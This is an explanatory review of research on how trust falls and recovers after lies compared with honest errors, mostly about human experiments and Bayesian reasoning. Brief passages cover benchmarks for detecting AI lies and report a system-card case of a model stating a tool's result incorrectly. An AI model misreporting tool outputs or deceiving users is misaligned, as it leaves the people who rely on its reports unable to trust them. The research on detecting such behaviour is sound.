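# Trust repair after discovered deception, by people and by AI systems

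## What do researchers mean by trust, and by breaking and repairing it?

Trust repair is anything a person does to win back trust after breaking it, such as apologising, denying the charge, explaining, promising to do better or paying compensation. Management scholars and psychologists began testing these efforts in experiments in the early 2000s, and robot and chatbot researchers have since borrowed much of their vocabulary. Much of the research compares dishonesty with honest failure.

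Suppose a manager asks an assistant, human or artificial, for last quarter's sales, which were $2.4 million. The assistant reports $4.2 million, either because of a misread column or despite knowing the correct figure. The manager may make the same bad decision in both cases. If the manager later finds out that the assistant misread a column, that is a reason to check the assistant's figures from now on. If the manager finds out that the assistant lied, that is a reason to doubt everything else the assistant has reported, including the figures that were right.

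### Trust and its grounds

In 1998 Denise Rousseau and three co-authors defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects good intentions or good conduct from them. Many later experiments start from that definition. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) splits trust into two parts. Trusting beliefs are what someone thinks of the other party, such as a manager's belief that an assistant is honest and good with numbers. Trusting intentions are the risks someone is willing to take because of those beliefs, such as sending the assistant's sales figure to the board unchecked. The beliefs usually influence the intentions, but a manager who thinks well of an assistant may still check a figure when an error would be serious.

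In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that trust is the willingness to take a risk, and that taking the risk is a separate, later step. They also distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any foul play, so the employee runs no real risk. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, yet nobody would trust that boss with bad news.

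Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that people look for in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words. The three can vary separately. For example, a mentor with great skill and integrity may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to the mentor.

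The misread column counts against the assistant's ability, but not its benevolence or integrity. The knowing misstatement counts against its integrity, and probably also its benevolence, since someone who wished the manager well would have less reason to lie. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition". A user who sees a chatbot as a sort of calculator can therefore judge it inaccurate, but would have trouble judging it dishonest.

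### Errors, selfishness, broken promises and lies

A trust violation is any conduct that fails to meet the expectations on which trust was based. Studies often group several kinds together. If the assistant misreads the column, that is an error. If the assistant pockets the petty cash without telling anyone, that is selfish conduct, which doesn't require a false statement. If the assistant says "I will check this by Friday" and then doesn't, that is a broken promise, though the assistant may have meant it at the time. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to get someone to believe it.

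A person who makes a promise they don't intend to keep is lying about their intentions, but the recipient often cannot tell whether a broken promise was a lie or was sincere when it was made. This ambiguity affects the best-known experiment on the subject, *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), in which the deception consisted of written promises to return money that the partner then kept.

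Deception also includes more than lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that a footballer's feint deceives without words, and that leaving something out can deceive too. For example, the assistant might report a correct sales total but omit that half of it came from a single order that will never recur. Deception requires an intention or goal of producing the false belief, so someone who misleads by accident has not deceived anybody.

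Most researchers use a coarser division. They call a breach a competence violation when people attribute it to lack of skill, and an integrity violation when people attribute it to lack of principle. (Robot studies tend to say "performance" and "moral" violation.) The same event can be either, depending on which explanation people accept. Kim and colleagues used a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job, and varied whether the accusation was of incompetence or dishonesty. A finding about "integrity violations" is therefore not necessarily about lies. It may concern theft, favouritism or an unproved accusation. Kim and colleagues studied unproved accusations, on the assumption, which they checked in a pilot study, that suspicion alone lowers trust. Discovered deception is narrower, because the deceived person knows that it happened.

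Distinguishing an AI system's lies from its errors requires a test that does not depend on whether the system has beliefs in the human sense. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same factual question several times with no pressure to lie, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count it as a lie when the model contradicts that answer in a statement that someone is meant to believe. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both settings has made an error.

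The test does not settle every case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that such a contradiction can also come from a trained reflex, from playing a role, or from a prompt that has changed what the model takes to be true. Anthropic found a real case of a wrong figure when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, and described it in February 2026 in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. A software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic analysed the model's internal computation and found evidence against planned deception. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that earlier result overrode the tool's output. But just after the model answered, internal features associated with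 deception and mistakes became active, which suggests that it then detected the mismatch. A user who compared the answer with the tool's log would see only a false report.

### Money, ratings and reliance

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, describe two traditions of measuring trust. Researchers in one infer trust from people's choices, typically in a game, while those in the other ask people about their expectations and intentions. Researchers who study AI advice also measure trust by whether people follow the advice.

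The standard trust game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers get $10 each. The first can pass any part of that to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The second then decides how much to return. If the first player passes all $10, the second has $40, the original $10 plus the tripled $30. Returning $15 would leave them with $15 and $25, so both would gain, while returning nothing would leave them with $0 and $40. A second player who cared only about money would always return nothing, and a first player who expected this would pass nothing.

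EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the results for the first 32 pairs, who played once and anonymously. Thirty of the 32 first players sent money, and five sent the full $10. All 32 sent an average of $5.16 and got back about 50 cents less than that on average. But of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

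The sum passed measures more than trust. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that people may also pass money because they enjoy being kind or because they have absorbed a norm that one should. Schweitzer and colleagues checked for this by asking their 262 participants after each round how much they trusted their partner. If passing reflects trust, participants should never report more trust in a round when they kept the money than in a round when they passed it. Only 24 participants broke that pattern, mostly once and by a single point on a seven-point scale, so passing was a good proxy for stated trust in that game.

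Questionnaires measure beliefs directly, but much depends on their wording. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses one item: "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" A respondent could answer "no" because the system seems unskilled or because it seems dishonest. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses a longer scale that scores moral trust and performance trust separately. This kind of scale is much better for research on lying, because discovering a lie could sharply lower the moral trust score without changing the performance trust score.

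Reliance means acting on another's advice or leaving a task to them. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) measured it by how often people switched to an AI assistant's answer when it differed from their own. Participants worked through 30 problems. On each one they answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's answer and how confident it was, then gave a final answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Ratings and behaviour moved together. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct answers when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. But participants were asked only how far the assistant would help with the task, and had no reason to think it was lying, so these results concern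 trust in its ability.

In other studies, people's stated trust does not match their behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI systems' accuracy, especially in mathematics, but relied on them heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They had high trust in human experts but made little use of them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices carried incentives. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust cannot substitute for observed behaviour, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

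A study of lying that measures only reliance could find no damage to trust because participants had no alternative to relying on the person or system that lied. A study that measures only ratings of trust could find great damage that never affects what people do. A fall in trust is also not always harmful. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the other party is, so a user who trusted a chatbot too much may be better off trusting it less after catching it in a lie.

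### The drop, the return and the final level

Repair and recovery are different. Kim and colleagues define repair efforts as activities aimed at making someone's trusting beliefs and intentions more positive after a perceived violation. Recovery is how trust changes after the violation, and it can happen without any repair effort if the violator behaves well for long enough.

Three quantities describe the path: how far trust falls, how fast it comes back, and where it settles. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to their data that captures the last two. In a simplified form, trust after n further encounters equals

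A − B·e^(−dn)

where A is the level at which trust finally settles, B is the distance between that level and the low point just after the violation, and d is the speed of the return. (For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to pass money, the formula gives the log-odds of passing.) The size of the drop is the level before the violation minus the low point, A − B.

Suppose two managers each rate an assistant 6 out of 7, and both ratings fall to 2 after a violation. The first manager's trust recovers completely (A = 6) but slowly (d = 0.5). The second's recovers only in part (A = 4.5) but faster (d = 1.5). After one further encounter, the first manager is at 3.6 and the second at 3.9. After four, they are at 5.5 and 4.5, and the second will rise no further. A researcher who measured trust only once, early on, would have ranked the second manager's recovery above the first's, even though the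 first manager ends up trusting the assistant more. This is a practical problem because Lewicki and colleagues observe that most studies measure trust at a single moment.

"Full recovery" can mean returning to the person's own earlier level of trust or catching up with a comparison group that suffered some other violation. Schweitzer and colleagues, who followed trust over seven rounds, tested the second. They compared people whose partner had kept the money after a false promise with people whose partner had kept it without promising anything. In the main studies by Kim and colleagues, participants gave their judgments after the accused person had responded to the accusation. "Repair" in those studies means that one response left trust higher than another did, not that trust returned to where it would have been without the accusation.

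## Does trust recover more slowly after a lie?

In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a partner who had lied and kept the money won back less trust than a partner who had kept it without lying. The gap widened over the next few rounds, although both partners were behaving equally well. Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Their data are much stronger evidence of the gap than of a permanent loss of trust, and they provide no reliable evidence that the lies made trust return more slowly.

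### Two lies, then five honest rounds

The experiment used a simplified trust game. In each round, the participant got $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. (Participants could also take $3 and leave $3 for the partner, but few did.) All 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played the sender. The partner was fictitious, and the experimenters had fixed its moves in advance. It returned nothing in rounds one and two, then $9, half the pot, in each of rounds three to seven.

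Both players were supposed to record a decision every round, so participants found out what the partner had chosen even when they kept their $6. Someone who stopped passing after round two would still see the partner become honest. The experimenters said there would be at least seven rounds and announced the last one just before it began. Afterwards, they paid participants what they had earned in one round drawn at random.

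Only the messages differed between groups. Half the participants received a handwritten note before round one, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you", and another before round two saying the partner would "really return $12 this time". The other half received a sheet on which the partner had ticked a box declining to send a message. Before round three, each half was split into four groups of 30 to 39 people. One group received no further message, one a promise to return $9 in every round, one an apology, and one both the promise and the apology.

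The broken promises in these notes are about as close to plain lies as broken promises can be. The partner supposedly sent the note and chose what to return in the same round, so participants had little reason to think that the partner had meant the promise but something had then prevented it from being kept.

### A lower ceiling or a slower climb?

Schweitzer and colleagues fitted the recovery curve to the choices in each group. In full, the log-odds that a participant passes the money in round r, for rounds three to six, are

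a + A − B·e^(−d(r−3))

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where 0 is a 50 per cent chance, 2.2 is 90 per cent and −2.2 is 10 per cent. The term a is the participant's own inclination to trust, included because some people are warier than others throughout. In round three the exponent is zero, so trust starts at A − B and then rises towards A at speed d. The model has one extra term for the change between rounds two and three, when the promise or apology arrived, and another for round seven, when people pass less because the game is about to end.

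For a participant of average inclination (a = 0) whose partner never sent a message, the estimates are A = 4.37, B = 7.40 and d = 0.745. With these values, the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of passing in round three. The chance rises to 70 per cent after one honest round, 94 after two and 97 after three, and would level off at 99. For a participant who received the two lies and nothing afterwards, the estimates are A = 0.35, B = 3.16 and d = 2.8. The chance starts at 6 per cent, rises to 54 after one honest round, and then levels off just below 59.

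These figures are approximate and describe one average person. Groups contain both wary and trusting people, which makes group averages less extreme. From the earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report, the long-run chance of passing can be estimated at about 89 per cent without the lies and 52 per cent with them. This fall of 0.37 in the probability of trusting is their main result.

On these estimates, trust returned faster after the lies but stopped at a lower level. The difference in speed means little, because its standard error (2.75) is larger than the estimate (2.06). The difference in final level matters more, but it is also hard to estimate. In early rounds, a slow recovery looks much the same as one that will stop at a low level, and the researchers had only four rounds from which to estimate a starting point, a speed and a final level for each group.

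The study's estimate of the long-run gap is much less certain than its round-six result. In round six, participants whose partner had lied were 36 percentage points less likely to pass, with a standard error of 7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The long-run gap is 37 points, but its standard error is 17, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 70 points. Nobody played those later rounds, so the claim that trust "never fully recovers" is a projection of the curve. If participants had played thirty rounds, the gap might have lasted or closed.

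Full recovery here means catching up with the other group, not returning to where trust began. In the two groups that received no message before round three, participants passed 45 per cent of the time over the first two rounds when there were no lies, and 71 per cent of the time when there were. The estimated long-run level after the lies, 52 per cent, falls well short of 71. But the lies themselves had raised that figure, and 52 is slightly above the rate at which participants without any encouragement trusted a stranger. (Their 45 per cent includes choices made after the first $0 return, so their trust at the very start may have been higher.)

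### What a promise or an apology added

The table shows the estimated change in the chance of passing, in percentage points. The bottom row combines two effects that Schweitzer and colleagues report separately.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
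| Promise after two lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

Just after the second $0 return, the lies made no difference because both groups had almost stopped passing. The groups diverged once their partners began returning $9. The same returns restored much more trust among people whose partner had been selfish than among people whose partner had lied.

When the partner had not lied, a promise raised the chance that participants would pass in round three by 58 percentage points, before the partner had done anything to earn their trust. The advantage then faded, because participants who had received no promise could see the partner's honest returns for themselves. When participants had already seen the partner lie twice, the same promise added about 7 points in round three.

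The exact size of that difference is uncertain. The groups that later received a promise already differed from the others in round two. Among participants with no lies, they were 13 percentage points more likely to pass, and among participants with lies, they were 15 points less likely. Such imbalances happen with about 30 people in a group. The effect in round three is too large to dismiss because of them, but another sample could easily give a different number.

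The apology had no significant effect, early or late, with or without lies. It expressed regret for "taking so much" but did not mention the false statements, so participants who minded the lie more than the money got no apology for the lie. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that it contained no explanation and no offer to pay anything back. The apology in Kim and colleagues' job-candidate study included an assurance that the offence would not recur, which makes it partly a promise. Schweitzer and colleagues recruited the two apology-only groups later than the other six, so any difference between the two intakes could hide or mimic an effect of the apology.

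The researchers go further than these results in their abstract, where they state that trust never fully recovers after deception, even when the partner sends both a promise and an apology. With both messages, the estimated long-run chance of passing was about 73 per cent after lies and 86 per cent without lies. This gap of about 12 points is a third of the gap with no later messages, and none of the contrasts they report tests it.

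Stated trust fits the lasting-damage account better. After the final round, participants rated how trustworthy, honest and reliable the partner was and how much integrity it had. When the partner had sent no later message, the selfish partner averaged 3.48 out of 7, below the middle of the scale even after five fair splits in a row, and the lying partner averaged 2.21. When the partner had sent a promise, the selfish one averaged 4.77 and the lying one 2.65.

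### What the lies earned

At first, the lies persuaded more people to pass money, which the partner then kept. With no later message, the lying partner earned an average of $12.92 a round in rounds one and two, and the silent partner earned $8.30. The lies were worth $4.62 a round, or $9.24 over the two rounds.

In rounds three to six, the lying partner played honestly and earned $3.31 a round, $1.89 less than the silent partner's $5.20. Over those four rounds the liar lost $7.56, which left $1.68 of the early gain. A fifth ordinary round would have used that up, but the fifth honest round in the experiment was also the announced last round, when people passed less anyway. After a fifth ordinary round, the liar would be worse off overall. If the long-run estimates are right, the gap would then widen to $3.33 a round, with the liar earning $4.71 and the silent partner $8.04.

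Those figures come from the paper's table of earnings. Its text gives different figures for what it describes as the same comparison. There, earnings per round were $12.10 with lies against $8.53 without in the first two rounds, and $3.95 against $6.48 in the next four. On those numbers, the lies gained $7.14 in total and then cost $2.53 a round, so the gain was gone in the third honest round. The figures in the text match the averages over all four groups with lies and all four without, including the groups that later received promises and apologies, so the table is the better guide to lies with no later message.

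Either way, the liar gained money in a short relationship and lost money in a longer one. In the long run, the two players together would earn $12.28 a round after lies and $16.72 without them, out of a possible $18. The liar would bear $3.33 of that $4.44 loss. The participant would bear the other $1.11, by keeping a safe $6 when a partner who was now honest would have returned $9.

### Other explanations for the gap

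The silent partner twice took $18 and returned nothing, which no participant could attribute to an honest mistake. The experiment therefore measures what lies add to the effect of selfish conduct. If selfishness damages trust at least as much as an honest mistake does, lies combined with selfishness should damage it more than a mistake, but Schweitzer and colleagues did not measure that difference.

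There were also two lies, and the second repeated an offer that had just proved false. People might forgive one false promise but give up on a partner who repeats it. No group received only one lie, so the 37 points do not measure the effect of a single lie.

The lies also changed what participants did before recovery began, which is a more awkward problem. In round two, people who had received the notes were 35 percentage points more likely to pass, so more of them got nothing back. Some of their later reluctance may come from that loss rather than from the false statement. Participants who passed in the early rounds tended to recover trust faster, which would count against this explanation. But they were probably more trusting to begin with, and Schweitzer and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion. An experimenter could separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the loss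 by making everyone pass in rounds one and two, so that both groups lost the same amount.

The notes also led people to expect $12. A partner who sincerely promised $12 and then could not pay would have disappointed them just as much without lying. An experiment with such a partner would show how much of the damage comes from disappointment and how much from dishonesty. Participants in the comparison group knew that their partner could have written to them and had chosen not to, so they may have started with lower hopes than if no message had been possible.

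The design made it easier for both partners to regain trust, because participants saw every honest return whether or not they took part. Outside the game, a person who feels cheated can usually leave, and then never sees whether the cheat reforms. Schweitzer and colleagues expect trust to recover less in other settings than it did in the game, except where people are stuck with each other, as with an untrustworthy boss.

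No direct replication of the experiment appears to exist, twenty years after its publication.

### Breaches at the start and breaches later

In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) tested whether it matters if a partner misbehaves before building up any record of good conduct. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both partners in the experiment misbehaved in the first two rounds.

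Participants played against a programmed partner that they believed was a person. The partner defected in two consecutive trials (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12), then cooperated in the next 30. In a control group, it never defected. After 20 of the 30 trials, participants learned that ten remained. Lount and colleagues used participants' cooperation in those last ten trials to measure trust, since players have less future cooperation to protect as the end approaches.

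In the first experiment, with 138 students, participants cooperated in 69 per cent of the last ten trials if the partner had defected at the start, 77 per cent if it had defected in trials 6 and 7, 92 per cent if in trials 11 and 12, and 88 per cent if it had never defected. In the second experiment, with 108 students, the corresponding figures were 61, 82, 86 and 83 per cent. As few as five cooperative trials before the defection seem to have reduced the later loss of cooperation, more clearly in the second experiment than in the first.

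The second experiment also tracked participants' anger and their opinion of the partner. A breach at the start produced the most anger and the lowest opinion. The anger faded and did not explain later cooperation, but the low opinion did. Once Lount and colleagues accounted for participants' opinion of the partner right after the breach, the timing of the breach no longer predicted how much participants cooperated at the end.

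Nobody lied in these experiments, yet a breach at the start still left a gap of about 20 points after more than twenty cooperative trials. This seems to conflict with the conclusion that trust recovers from selfish conduct if there is no deception. Schweitzer and colleagues could not have seen such a gap, because they had no group whose partner was honest from the beginning. But their estimate of 89 per cent after silent selfishness allows a shortfall of at most 11 points, so the two results still differ somewhat. The games also differed, and Lount and colleagues first gave participants a text on the benefits of cooperation, which may have made an immediate defection more shocking.

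*When Trust Backfires* gives some evidence that expectations matter in this way. Its experiments also used repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and primed participants to feel high or low trust before play began. Those primed for low trust were more likely to tolerate early defections than those primed for high trust. They kept cooperating more and felt less distrust, apparently because they expected a stranger to be cautious at first.

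Later breaches also reduced trust. In the first experiment by Lount and colleagues, participants who suffered a late breach went on to cooperate about as much as the control group, but they rated their partner's trustworthiness at 5.07 out of 7, compared with 6.28 in the control group. On the last trial, when cooperating could no longer influence later trials, participants who had experienced any breach cooperated less than those who had not, though the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. This difference suggests that some of the restored cooperation was self-interested. The same may be true in the trust game, where participants also passed much less once they knew the round was the last.

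It is hard to tell from these findings how much a lie would damage trust after a long honest relationship. Defections did less lasting damage after good conduct. But Lount and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a breach after about fifteen cooperative rounds provoked stronger emotions and a larger fall in cooperation than one after about five. A lie could have a different effect from either, because it gives the victim a reason to wonder whether the earlier good conduct was genuine.

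### Few studies follow trust over time

The limited evidence suggests that trust returns more slowly after a deliberate breach than after a failure of competence, but a deliberate breach need not involve a false statement. The most useful comparison would follow people over many rounds after a lie and after an honest mistake that cost them the same amount. Few researchers have done anything close to this.

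Like Lewicki and colleagues, Hu (2020) criticizes studies that measure trust only once. Hu's *How Interpersonal Trust Can Change* quotes a review that covered more than 300 articles and found "relatively little progress in understanding trust dynamics".

Some experiments compare the right kinds of violation but do not track how trust recovers over time. *Is Trust for Sale?* compared competence violations with integrity violations in a laboratory experiment with 137 psychology students at Ghent University, and measured trusting behaviour instead of stated intentions. But it focused on how much compensation the violator paid and did not trace a recovery curve.

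Other experiments tracked trust over time but did not compare recovery after a lie with recovery after other breaches. In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, participants played 15 rounds of a trust game with a partner that normally returned 34 to 44 per cent of the tripled money. In rounds five to seven, it returned 10 per cent or less. The researchers used three low returns in a row to make the breach look deliberate, so no participant experienced one that looked accidental. *Dynamic Trust Processes after Violation* also used a repeated game to follow how trust fell and recovered. It varied how serious the breach was and whether the other player belonged to the participant's own group, but not whether the player had lied.

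Evidence from outside the laboratory is even more limited. Hu surveyed employees five times about events at work that might have changed their trust in someone. Good events raised trust, though the effect faded over three weeks. Hu found no support for an effect of bad events, though they had lowered trust in Hu's own laboratory game. The survey was not about lies in particular, so it does not show that lies at work leave trust unchanged. But it does show that an effect that is clear among strangers playing for money may be hard to find among colleagues, who have other reasons to trust or distrust each other.

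*How Can I Trust You Again?* surveyed people who had discovered a romantic partner's betrayal, which matters much more to the people involved than a breach between strangers. Their trust was high before the betrayal and fell steeply on discovery. By the time they completed the survey, it had risen again by about one scale point, with wide variation between people. Schweitzer and colleagues found the same partial recovery among strangers. But the survey had no comparison group of people whose partners had hurt them without lying about it, and a romantic betrayal usually involves an injury that would hurt even if the partner had confessed at once.

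## Why does one lie count for more than one mistake?

The usual explanation is that people learn more about someone's character from a lie than about someone's skill from a mistake. Psychologists call an act diagnostic if it helps to distinguish one kind of person from another. Most people expect a skilled colleague to make a mistake now and then, but they don't expect an honest colleague to lie. By the same reasoning, trust returns slowly after a lie because dishonest people also tell the truth most of the time, so a true statement is only weak evidence of honesty.

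### What skilled and honest people are expected to do

In 1979, the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that when people infer traits from behaviour, they assume that people at one end of a trait are limited in what they do, while people at the other end are not. As Kim and colleagues explain, people assume that someone with great skill can perform well or badly, depending on effort and the demands of the task, while someone with little skill can only perform badly. A skilled analyst might misread a column, but an unskilled one could not build a flawless financial model. One success is therefore good evidence of skill, and one failure is weak evidence against it.

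People judge honesty in the opposite way to ability. They assume that an honest person will be honest in every situation, while a dishonest person's behavior will depend on what they stand to gain and who is watching. Either kind of person could write a truthful sales report, but a lie in the report suggests that the writer is dishonest. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a baseball player who hits one home run is a home-run hitter even if they strike out afterwards, and someone who embezzles once is an embezzler even if they steal nothing for years.

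*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Reeder and other colleagues later tested these assumptions. Participants thought that, for a reward, a very dishonest person would be more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person would be to try to act very dishonestly. They also thought a very intelligent person could pretend to be very unintelligent better than the reverse.

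Skowronski and Carlston developed the idea in a 1989 review of why bad behaviour affects impressions so strongly. They argued that bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly, so bad behaviour separates the two groups better. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov argue that when people judge either skill or morality, they give more weight to behaviour they think is rare. Exceptional performances and immoral acts are both rare, so both strongly affect impressions.

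This could explain why partners who lied in the trust game lost so much trust, even though the silent partners had also kept the money. Keeping the money was fairly common in the original version of the game. If fewer people would promise to return the money and then keep it, the broken promise is stronger evidence of bad character. To test this, researchers would need to ask participants how common they thought each act was.

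### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a manager is 90 per cent sure that an assistant is honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. Honest assistants lie in 0.1 per cent of their statements and dishonest ones in 5 per cent. After each statement that the manager checks,

new odds of honesty = old odds × (chance of that statement from an honest assistant ÷ chance of it from a dishonest one)

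A dishonest assistant is 50 times as likely to lie as an honest one, so one lie cuts the odds that the assistant is honest from 9 to 0.18. The manager's confidence in the assistant's honesty falls from 90 per cent to about 15 per cent.

An honest assistant's statements are true 99.9 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one's are true 95 per cent of the time, so each true statement multiplies the odds that the assistant is honest by only about 1.05. It takes about 78 true statements in a row to offset the lie and return the manager's belief to 90 per cent. The number would be the same for any other starting belief.

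Now suppose the manager is 90 per cent sure that the assistant is skilled. Skilled assistants make an error in 10 per cent of tasks and unskilled ones in 50 per cent. One error cuts the manager's belief to about 64 per cent. Each later success multiplies the odds that the assistant is skilled by 1.8, so three successes are enough to restore the manager's original belief.

The table adds two variations on the lie.

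| | Rate for a good assistant | Rate for a bad assistant | Belief after one failure | Good results needed to regain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% | 50% | 64% | 3 |
| Lie | 0.1% | 5% | 15% | 78 |
| Lie that honest people tell more often | 1% | 5% | 64% | 39 |
| Lie from a habitual liar | 0.1% | 50% | 2% | 9 |

In the third row, the lie and the error do the same initial damage, but recovery from the lie takes 39 good results instead of three. This is because the dishonest assistant tells the truth 95 per cent of the time, so it looks almost the same as an honest one from day to day. In the last row, the dishonest assistant lies half the time. One lie then does severe damage, but nine true statements are enough to repair it, because a habitual liar would be unlikely to produce them.

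The manager's belief always recovers eventually in this model, whereas the curve that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the trust game levels off. But recovery can be slow enough to look like permanent damage. After five true statements, the belief would have risen only from 15 to 19 per cent.

Some honest behaviour provides no evidence of honesty. A dishonest assistant that knows the manager will check every figure would report the truth as reliably as an honest one. Accurate reports then leave the odds that the assistant is honest unchanged, so no number of them restores trust. Statements that the manager never checks don't help either, because the manager doesn't know whether they were true.

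### A lie has to look intentional

The example assumes that the manager knows the false figure was a lie. People care a lot about intent, which Gilbert and Malone illustrate with two nephews who each break one of their aunt's expensive vases. The nephew who did it on purpose gets a far worse punishment than the reprimand given to the one who did it by accident. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray (2008), in *Beyond Belief*, cite a similar finding by Elangovan and colleagues that trust eroded when people thought a violation was deliberate, but suffered less when they thought the violator had been unable to meet expectations.

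Liars lose less trust when their lies could be mistakes. Suppose the manager discovers a false figure but cannot tell whether it was a lie or an error, and that honest and dishonest assistants both make errors in 10 per cent of their reports. Counting lies as well as errors, an honest assistant gives a false figure in about 10.1 per cent of reports and a dishonest one in about 15 per cent. The manager's belief in the assistant's honesty should therefore fall only from 90 to about 86 per cent, whereas proof of a lie would lower it to 15 per cent.

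### Bad news and good news

Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, argues more broadly that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In a survey that Slovic (1998) archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, people rated how much each of 45 invented news events about the management of a nuclear power plant would, on its own, raise or lower their trust in the managers. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, report that bad news had a much greater impact than good news in Slovic's research. They found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

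These surveys compare bad news with good news, so they don't test whether lies do more damage than mistakes. Bad news about a power plant may reflect dishonesty, incompetence or both. Reeder and Brewer's model predicts the opposite pattern for skill, since a success should reveal more about ability than a failure.

The worked example suggests a way to reconcile the two. If well-run plants have an accident on 0.1 per cent of days and badly run ones on 5 per cent, the arithmetic is the same as for the lie. One accident would destroy most of the public's confidence, and each safe day would restore very little of it. A failure of competence can therefore be as damaging as a lie if competent people almost never fail in that way. On this view, lies usually damage trust more than mistakes do because honest people lie less often than skilled people err.

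*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. People's responses to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry, as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

### Small lapses are different

People expect honest people to be dishonest in minor ways. Rusconi and colleagues asked 48 Italian students how likely people with various traits were to act out of character. On average across 15 moral traits, the students thought people with a virtue were about 6 percentage points more likely to act against it than people with the opposite vice were to behave well. In a later study, participants thought a sincere person would "omit some information" or "cover for somebody" more often than an insincere person would tell the truth or disclose their feelings to someone they loved.

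This is the reverse of Reeder and Brewer's pattern for extreme behaviour. Across all four studies (409 participants), the asymmetry was about the same for competence as for morality. Rusconi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which serious bad behaviour, such as causing an accident and driving off, outweighed good behaviour in people's impressions. With milder acts, such as pushing to the front of a queue, bad behaviour did not outweigh good.

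On this account, a minor departure from the truth, such as a small omission, should therefore reduce trust much less than a serious lie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest assistants leave out something inconvenient in 40 per cent of their reports and dishonest ones in 65 per cent. One omission would then cut the manager's belief that the assistant is honest from 90 to 85 per cent, and a single complete report would restore it.

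### Bad impressions can be easier to revise

*Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) found that people hold bad impressions less firmly than good ones. Participants predicted the choices of two characters who repeatedly decided whether to give someone in another room painful electric shocks for money. The "bad" character needed £0.43 for each additional shock, while the "good" one needed £2.40. After each prediction, participants learned whether they were right. They also rated how nasty or nice each character was, and how sure they were of that rating.

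The researchers modelled learning with a rule that *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes. In simplified form,

new belief = old belief + uncertainty × surprise

where surprise is the gap between what the character did and what the participant expected. Someone who is less certain of their opinion therefore changes it more in response to the same surprise. In the second study, with 163 participants, the average uncertainty rating was 33 for the bad character and 24 for the good one. Participants still acted on their bad impressions, and entrusted the good character with about twice as much money. When another group predicted the performance of a weak and a strong basketball player, Siegel and colleagues found no such difference in certainty.

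In the final study, 364 participants watched a character whose behaviour changed. When behaviour improved, impressions of a bad character rose more than impressions of a good one. Siegel and colleagues suggest that this flexibility helps people to forgive. But across both characters, ratings moved about twice as much when behaviour got worse (about 22 points) as when it got better (11 points).

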